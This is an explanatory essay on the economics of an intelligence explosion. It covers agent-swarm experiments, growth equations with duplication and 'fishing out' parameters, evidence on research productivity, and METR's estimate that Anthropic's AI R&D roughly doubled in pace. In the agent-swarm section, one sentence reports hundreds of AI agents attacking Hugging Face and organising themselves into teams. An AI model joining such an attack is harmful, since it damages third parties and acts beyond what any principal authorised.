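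Another is duplication. Economists often model it by assuming that the pace of work is proportional to the number of workers raised to a power λ, sometimes called the "stepping on toes" parameter. At λ = 1, doubling the number of workers doubles the pace. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. That is close to economists' estimates for teams of people. At those values, 10,000 agents would work only about 100 to 630 times as fast as one.

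The last limit comes from steps that must follow one another. If a share *s* of a job is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, *N* workers finish it 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The table gives the speed-up of the whole job under each assumption.

| Members | Divides perfectly | λ = 0.6 | 1% sequential | 10% sequential |
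|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 99 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 4,000 | 100 | 10 |

If 10 per cent of the work has to be done in sequence, the first hundred members provide nearly all of the benefit. Faster minds, such as Hanson's sped-up programmers, would also shorten the sequential steps, as long as those steps consist of thinking.

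Better organisation could reduce these costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the pace of growth depends partly on how quickly technology improves people's ability to use large amounts of research effort at once. The institute still expects the automation of research to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual argument for its timing incomplete.

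### One AI agent against many

The only controlled evidence on large groups of artificial minds comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents built on the same model share its training, but each normally has its own working memory and exchanges text with the others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes some systems that set several agents to work on the same problem and others that give each agent a separate subtask.

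*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of agents in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps. In some groups the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In others they debated, worked under a coordinating agent, or did both. The table compares the groups' scores with the single agent's.

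| Task | Lowest reported change | Highest reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft. A group with a coordinator gave the lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three agents, but only the crafting was necessary. Groups used between 58 and 515 per cent more computation than a single agent, depending on the arrangement. They also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the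 time.

Because the budgets were equal, each member of a group had fewer steps than the single agent. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed amount of effort helps, and is weaker evidence about the effect of adding effort. The software and administration results come from only 20 tasks per combination. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

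*PACE* (2026), which combines hundreds of comparisons from several studies, found a similar pattern. Groups beat one agent making a single attempt in 37 per cent of cases, but beat one agent allowed several attempts in only 24 per cent. Where researchers controlled how much thinking each side did, groups trailed by 0.012 on average. In one study, groups led when each agent could produce only 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, which cut its thinking off midway, but the single agent led from 500 tokens upward.

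A group's main difficulty seems to be getting information from the member who has it to the member who needs it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) spreads the facts needed for a task across several agents. Pairs of agents performed 15 to 49 per cent worse than one agent that had all the facts, and on the harder tasks groups of 50 performed 80 to 100 per cent worse. As groups grew, agents also sent fewer messages relative to the size of the group, even though they needed more. However, one agent could hold all the facts in these tests, and groups are most useful when no single member can.

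Anthropic tested something similar with groups of four agents making decisions such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew supported the wrong choice, but each agent also had facts of its own that, when combined, supported the right one. Groups using the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups using other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human groups have the same weakness, since discussion tends to focus on what everybody already knows.

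Newer models are better at working together, but their results are mixed. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. As the groups grew, the share of contributions accepted into the joint program fell sharply for two older models, often because the contributions conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high share accepted.

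In Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software, 45 cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the independent agents had to search, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage seems to have come mainly from choosing where to search. The group and the independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws, which suggests that using both methods would be better than enlarging either.

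### Do swarms make agents smarter?

In 2026 OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that we can't tell from the number of agents what the extra ones contributed. He thinks adding agents helps a good deal with speed, meaning solving more problems sooner, but much less with intelligence, meaning solving harder ones.

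Naam compares the assumptions in models of fast AI progress with the results of experiments. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. Naam reads experiments with larger groups of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain as the last or a smaller one. Even if output followed a power law, growing as the 0.1 power of the number of agents, doubling it would take 1,024 times as many agents.

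He admits that the data are thin. Test scores are also an awkward measure of a group's ability, because they can't exceed 100 per cent and must level off even if the group keeps improving. The results on speed are firmer. According to Understanding AI, the biggest gain in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 came from going from one agent to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

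The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who has led the company's work on groups of agents, gave them less than 10 per cent of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result and the strength of the model the rest. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI had not run the comparison because of its cost. But in September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that groups outscored single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and that the single agent could not do one task at all. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. It isn't clear how far this holds beyond the few tasks they tried.

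Ways of linking agents may improve too. Brown says that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. The hundreds of agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 divided themselves into teams without being told to. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong to expect people to spend a long time learning to organise agents, because AI can learn to organise work too. Training could plausibly reduce communication overhead and duplicated work, but it could not remove steps that have to happen in order.

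### Distance

Fast emulations would need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to converse comfortably, because signals take longer to cross greater distances. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 0.13 seconds to get there and back. A human hardly notices this delay, but a mind with a speed-up of 1,000 would experience it as a wait of two minutes and 13 seconds after every remark. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which stretches the wait to more than three minutes. At a speed-up of a million, the wait would feel like 37 hours even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light.

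Capacity would be much less of a problem than delay. An emulation talking a thousand times faster than a human would produce about 39,000 bits per second, and a single optical fibre carries billions. Two such minds far apart could easily send each other whole libraries, but the delay would prevent them from holding a conversation. Present AI agents often spend several seconds writing a message, so the delay from distance hardly affects them.

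Distance acts like a sequential step in Amdahl's law. Suppose a project needs 1,000 exchanges between opposite sides of the Earth, each depending on the last. Over fibre, the signals alone take 200 seconds, however fast the minds are. That is a little over three minutes to a human watching the project, but more than two days to minds running 1,000 times faster. Hanson expects emulations to avoid such delays by crowding into a few dense cities.

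## Do ideas get harder to find faster than minds multiply?

More minds, or better connected ones, would do more research, but each discovery may make the next one harder. Economists put both effects into one equation, in which growth speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

### The growth equation

The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it to study AI systems that build their own successors. Written as a growth rate, it is

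growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive a single researcher is.

The exponent λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter, allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones, which economists call "fishing out". Each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 0.6 the same number of researchers produces about a third less growth.

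With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero slows growth. If β is 0.6 and the first doubling of technology takes 12 months, the tenth takes 42 years and all ten together take 122. Technology has kept growing steadily in practice because the number of researchers has kept rising.

### When technology supplies the researchers

Now suppose that the researchers are emulations or other software. Their number is L = C × A, where C is the amount of hardware they run on and A is the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Better technology now has two effects. It uses up easy ideas, as before, but it also adds researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

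growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If the hardware stays fixed, the growth rate rises as technology improves when λ is larger than β. Growth is exponential when they are equal and slows down when λ is smaller.

Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and each doubling of technology divides it by 2^β. Technology can therefore double r times before harder ideas cancel the benefit of the extra researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of researchers allows more than one doubling of technology, which in turn more than doubles the number of researchers.

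Ord's paper uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. This r also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but away from that threshold the two definitions usually give different values, so a value from one paper can't be used directly in another paper's formula.

The table gives an example in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | r = λ/β | Ord's exponent | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
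|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.4 months | 90 months | 134 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 31 months | 200 months | 767 months |

Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better. Reaching that level takes seven and a half years at r = 1.2, compared with ten years at r = 1, so an r slightly above 1 produces acceleration without a sudden jump. After the tenth doubling, an authority that needed a year to act would see technology improve about fourfold before it acted. That would be difficult to manage, but the authority would have had more than seven years of visible acceleration to prepare.

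However, at r = 1.2 each set of ten doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the model reaches infinity just under 15 years from the start. The real process would depart from the model before then, if only because every trip round the loop takes some time. How much growth speeds up therefore depends on how much room there is above the starting point. With room for ten doublings, growth reaches about twice its original speed before it ends. With room for forty, the last ten doublings take about 11 months.

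All of these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If it took one month instead of twelve, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take seven and a half months. So knowing that r is above 1 doesn't help much in planning a response without also knowing how fast technology is improving when software takes over the research.

### Faster researchers

The penalty for duplicated effort applies to researchers who work at the same time. A researcher who runs twice as fast doesn't duplicate anybody's work, so λ for speed should be close to 1, as long as the research consists of thinking. In the bottom row of the table, using every improvement to make researchers faster instead of more numerous would raise r from 0.8 to 1.33. Ten doublings would then take about 62 months instead of 200.

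Yudkowsky's schedule, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case of the same equation, with λ = 1 and β = 0. These values mean that designers never duplicate work and that ideas never get harder to find. The second assumption is less plausible, because chip designers have needed far more effort for each successive doubling.

This matters for emulations because Hanson expects a fast emulation to cost no more per unit of thinking than a slow one. If he is right, an emulated research team could choose the combination of team size and speed that suited the problem. Estimates of λ from human teams, which can add people but can't speed them up, would then understate what emulations could do. But faster researchers don't make experiments run faster, and a fast mind that spends most of its time waiting for results loses much of this advantage.

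### How quickly have ideas become harder to find?

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They start from the identity that growth equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. To count researchers, they divide spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers, so that a firm that hires less talented people at lower pay doesn't appear to be doing more research.

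Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Over that period research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much growth. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, they estimate that research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. Their estimates of the industry-wide fall range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which firms' spending they count and how they weight it.

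They found the same pattern in other fields. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined, by around 10 per cent a year on average. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

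These results show that ideas get harder to find, but r depends on how fast they get harder compared with how fast technology improves. Dividing a technology's growth rate by the rate at which its research productivity falls gives a rough estimate of r for any value of λ, as long as growth is steady.

| Field | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | Rough r |
|---|---|---|---|
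| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 5 |
| A crop whose yield rises 2% a year | 2% | 5% | 0.4 |
| The US economy, if technology improves 1 to 2% a year | 1–2% | 5.1% | 0.2–0.4 |

Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of effort, is about 5. If emulations took over chip design and nothing else held it back, an r of 5 would mean strong acceleration. With λ = 0.6, ten doublings would take about seven years instead of twenty. Even if only Intel's spending counts as effort, which implies a 347-fold fall in research productivity, r is about 2.5. The 347-fold figure probably exaggerates how much harder the work became, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971 and has since grown enormously.

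But the estimate of 5 is probably too high. Advances in other sciences help chip designers, which makes the designers look more productive than they are and inflates r. Bloom and colleagues can ignore this because it only makes the fall in productivity they found look smaller. Their measure of effort also includes spending on equipment and materials, which extra minds don't supply. Doubling the transistors on a chip also doesn't necessarily double the number of emulations it can run, because memory and connections matter too.

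Some people object to measuring progress in doublings. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. By the end of the period, chips were millions of times as dense as at the start, so each doubling added millions of times as many transistors as a doubling had in the early 1970s. On that view, it is surprising that so little extra effort was needed. This is a reasonable objection to the word "harder", but doublings are the right unit for the feedback loop because doubling computing power doubles the number of minds.

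Alternatively, firms or whole countries may have become worse at research while ideas have stayed about as hard to find. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that used the same method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity. This makes a purely American explanation less likely, although research institutions could have declined in several countries at once.

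### Is software different?

Software matters most for rapid growth, because people can improve it without building anything. For emulations, better software would mean running the same mind with fewer calculations. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Better methods cut the training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

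We can't calculate r from efficiency gains alone, because it also depends on how quickly research effort grew. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past software progress found no self-sustaining acceleration "without additional feedback loops". A fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress on software, as they would on crops or chips. Cunningham and colleagues then add a feedback loop in which better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI improves the software. Progress accelerates only if the two effects together exceed the threshold. Their rough calculation from current data puts the combined effect below the threshold, though rising.

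Two studies of what would happen once AI did all of the software research are more optimistic. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on their work with a more detailed model. It acknowledges that both studies rely heavily on one set of estimates, by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

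All historical estimates for software also share a problem. While researchers were finding better methods, AI companies enormously increased their computing power, which the researchers used to run experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, r for researchers alone is lower than estimated. It could easily be below 1, since some of the estimates are close to 1.

Emulation software might improve in a few very large steps. If researchers first simulated a brain down to its small molecules and then found that simulating its neurons was enough, the ten-million-fold saving in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would allow about 23 doublings in the number of emulations the same hardware could run. But they could make that discovery only once, and they would learn little from a few such steps about β for the remaining improvements.

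### When minds also build hardware

The threshold of r = 1 assumes a fixed amount of hardware. In Hanson's economy, factories not only use better designs but also build more computers and more factories, which makes acceleration much easier.

Suppose r is below 1 and the amount of hardware doubles. The extra researchers produce r doublings of technology, which adds more researchers, who produce another r² doublings, and so on. The total is r + r² + r³ + …, or r/(1 − r) doublings. At r = 0.8, each doubling of hardware eventually leads to four doublings of technology. At r = 0.4, roughly the estimate for the whole economy, it leads to about two-thirds of a doubling. Even then, if hardware doubled every eleven weeks, as in the example where the economy spends a quarter of its output on copying itself, technology would double about every sixteen weeks.

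If better technology also lets factories copy themselves faster, the hardware's doubling time shrinks, and growth in the model becomes super-exponential for any r above zero. Ideas becoming harder to find can't prevent this by itself, however large β is, because the number of minds working on them keeps growing. Preventing it would take a limit on how fast the minds multiply, such as a shortage of energy, materials or land, or a fixed time to build a factory.

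If most of the progress comes from software running on existing computers, the return on research, r, determines whether growth accelerates or fades. Either would happen inside data centres, where outsiders would see little of it. If progress depends on an expanding industrial base, r matters less, and people would have more to see and regulate, such as mines, power stations and chip plants.

### Better minds instead of more minds

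The growth equation uses the number of researchers, but Good's argument was about machines that become better thinkers. According to Chalmers, that argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

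If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations to produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers's argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It works for any ability, as long as systems with more of it can create systems with still more. He suggests programming ability as an example. If programming ability grows this way, any ability that reliably improves along with it, such as some kinds of reasoning, will grow too.

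He considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind and offers two replies. One is that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design: Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. The other is that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

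The comparison with Turing is weaker than it looks, because it has two people working on the same problem at the same time, whereas the thesis needs better designers to keep pulling ahead as the remaining problems get harder. Bloom and colleagues found that the problems do get harder, and their result applies to designers of any ability. Gains can also shrink without ever stopping. If the first generation improves by 10 per cent, the second by 10/2 per cent, the third by 10/3 per cent and so on, intelligence rises without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. Chalmers's reply about speed is better, because it doesn't rely on the thesis.

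Chalmers also notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not make the emulations more intelligent. To produce smarter minds, emulations would have to modify themselves or design AI that isn't a copy of anyone.

### What can explode?

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, separates these possibilities more carefully. It distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. The inward explosion corresponds to growth in A and the outward one to growth in C. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson ranked the paper the best of the published responses apart from his own.

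Hutter then imagines a society of emulated people living in a simulated world. If their computing power is fixed, he thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible even with better algorithms. If extra computing power speeds up the people and their world equally, they notice only that the outside universe has slowed down. If it adds more people, the society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes smarter. Hutter also doubts that larger groups reliably make more intelligent decisions. Individuals should make better decisions when they have more time to think relative to their surroundings, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

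Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a perfect player, however fast their computer is. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though finding it by searching every line of play takes far too much computation. Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents could come closer and closer to it.

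Where humans fall on this scale is unknown. Hutter considers whether they are already near the top and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He finds it more plausible that much more intelligent beings are possible, since humans surpass dogs, and dogs surpass worms, in ways that go beyond speed. Even if humans are near the top, the growth equation still works, because a society of human-level minds can still have more and faster members.

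A scale with a maximum also makes the word "explosion" harder to apply. Hutter shows that if an agent's score rises steadily to 1, measuring 1/(1 − score) instead makes the same progress appear to explode. Ord gives the practical example of a system whose average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Chalmers accepts that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version, so he limits it to scales that match people's intuitions. The growth equation avoids much of this difficulty as long as A counts something definite, such as how many researchers a computer can run.

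### Kurzweil's law and his critics

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies reach diminishing returns, but argues that technology as a whole does not. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and by then another has begun to replace it. In computing, he traces steady improvement from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He argues that each new technology also provides better tools for developing the next, so the changes come faster.

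Despite his association with the word "singularity", Kurzweil doesn't expect growth to reach infinity. According to Ord, Kurzweil argued in 2003 for an equation in which the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. That equation produces doubly exponential growth, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. For example, growth is doubly exponential if the *n*th doubling takes 2/*n* years. Ord thinks doubly exponential growth could arise if each researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues, but that even a little duplicated effort or fishing out would prevent it.

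Bloom and colleagues tested something close to Kurzweil's claim. They asked whether research productivity might fall within each technology but hold steady overall as people moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors to gene editing. The figures for the whole economy show the 41-fold fall, so new technologies have not arrived quickly enough to offset the decline of old ones. Kurzweil's claim fits computing much better, since r is well above 1 there, but he was wrong to treat computing as typical. Hutter cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning that curves like Kurzweil's depend heavily on which data the author selects.

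Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in 2011 that progress faces a "complexity brake". They argued that the more scientists learn about something as complicated as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so understanding advances more slowly even while computers get faster. In the growth equation, that would mean a high β for understanding minds. Work on emulation supports their argument, since researchers have had a wiring diagram of a worm since 1986 and still can't reproduce its full range of behaviour. Progress in AI has not followed this pattern, because developers made language models far more capable by training them on more data with more computing power, without first working out how human thought works.

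Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objected that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially and then levels off. In 2002 he concluded that the pace of major change was already near its peak. Ord agrees that growth will probably level off, but an S-curve fitted to the early part of growth is a poor guide to when, because before the midpoint, curves with very different ceilings can fit the same data almost equally well. Ord also points out that if the growth equation need not be a simple power, returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether growth would eventually become singular.

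## What do measurements of AI's role in AI research show?

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Emulations are still hypothetical, so AI research is the only field where non-human minds help to improve their successors. This lets researchers compare the theory of feedback loops with what has happened. Economists have estimated the strength of the loop from public data, and in 2026 one AI company let outside evaluators study its internal records.

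### How strong is the feedback?

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three factors: the returns to research (r), how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient, meaning that the same training takes less computing. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the company never hires another researcher or buys another chip.

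During steady growth, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the number of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and the rest of the money went on chips, research effort roughly tripled each year. The table shows the r this implies for each growth rate of algorithmic efficiency they list. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

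| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates differ by a factor of five, ranging from below 1 to above 1. The calculation also leaves out the computing that companies use to run AI as a researcher, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no data.

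To combine the factors, they measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. Progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra unit on this scale makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per unit since coding agents appeared.

Five successive gains of 15 per cent roughly double research effort. The 15 per cent threshold therefore implies that doubling research effort produces about five units of capability, just enough to double research effort again. If each unit raises research effort by 9 per cent instead, five units raise it by only 54 per cent.

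The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. If r were twice the value used to calculate the threshold, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which is below the present 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that human researchers, AI researchers and experiments add up to a single quantity of effort. That assumption could overstate the loop's strength, because AI may help with only some parts of research, and software can't replace the computing that experiments need. But because the 9 per cent figure has been rising, they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

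### Speeding up despite diminishing returns

A loop below the threshold still multiplies any outside boost, just as each doubling of hardware can lead to further doublings of technology when r is below 1. At 9 per cent per unit, outside money that doubles a company's research effort once eventually leads to 2.6 doublings. If the outside money grows at a steady rate, software progress will speed up until it is about 2.6 times as fast as that money alone would make it, then level off. If the money stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

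Diminishing returns don't prevent this, because progress speeds up whenever research effort grows faster than the yield of each unit of effort falls.

AI's effect on software progress depends heavily on whether it gives researchers a single boost or a growing one. Suppose research effort triples every year and λ, the penalty for duplicated work, is 0.6. If a new model doubles every researcher's productivity overnight, software progress at first runs 52 per cent faster. But researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner, so the advantage shrinks to about 21 per cent after one year and 10 per cent after two. If new models instead double researchers' productivity every year, effort grows sixfold a year rather than threefold, and progress eventually runs 63 per cent faster. One year of measurements cannot easily distinguish these two cases.

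Ramez Naam reads the experiments with groups of agents as showing that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last. Progress could also speed up on this reading, but only if companies multiplied their agents at an ever faster rate or improved the agents themselves. Multiplying them by the same factor each year would at best keep the pace constant.

### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any change is due to AI.

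According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that the team saw data on each stage of training, the computing used for it, the test results of unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

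METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The table compares how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
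| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in about two. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the choice of method, which affects the estimate more. If the new pace were 1.1 times the earlier one, rather than about twice as fast, there would be hardly any acceleration.

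Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration only reflects scores catching up with ability, and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, in which case the other companies' scores distort the comparison.

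Estimates of the acceleration also depend heavily on models that the public has never used. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule that reading out. They certainly weaken it, but an estimate that depends on the latest few models could change again when new ones arrive.

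### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing used for training. But that computing may still have been growing, so the measurement doesn't test for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to speed up while outside inputs stay fixed.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace. Bot Mutiny notes that METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

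The result surprised some people who had thought hard about the question. According to uncutnews.ch, METR had reasoned that diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more computing made a large acceleration unlikely unless other inputs grew remarkably fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept the figure of about 2, but they still disagree among themselves.

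An acceleration of this size is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is below the threshold, since a loop of the strength they estimated could eventually multiply the pace by 2.6. The two results aren't fully independent, because the estimate's lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

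Anthropic's models mostly help its researchers and don't yet replace them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's observation that there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". OpenAI is still working towards an automated researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. The acceleration so far therefore comes from both people and AI. For it to sustain itself, AI's share of the work would have to keep growing.

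### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

Some of the evidence that AI caused the acceleration comes from asking employees how much it helps them, but people seem to be poor judges of this. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list their usual tasks, and assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer with it, yet afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current models. Programmers' tendency to misjudge how much AI helps them is more likely to have lasted.

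METR started a second trial that August, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026, wider use of AI had made this kind of trial harder to run, because it requires people to do some of their work without AI. The more they depend on AI, the less their work without it resembles what they would normally do.

Researchers have therefore relied on surveys instead. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median answers were that AI tools made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR expected the speed figure to be higher. Someone who uses AI to finish many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped is working faster, but may not be achieving much more.

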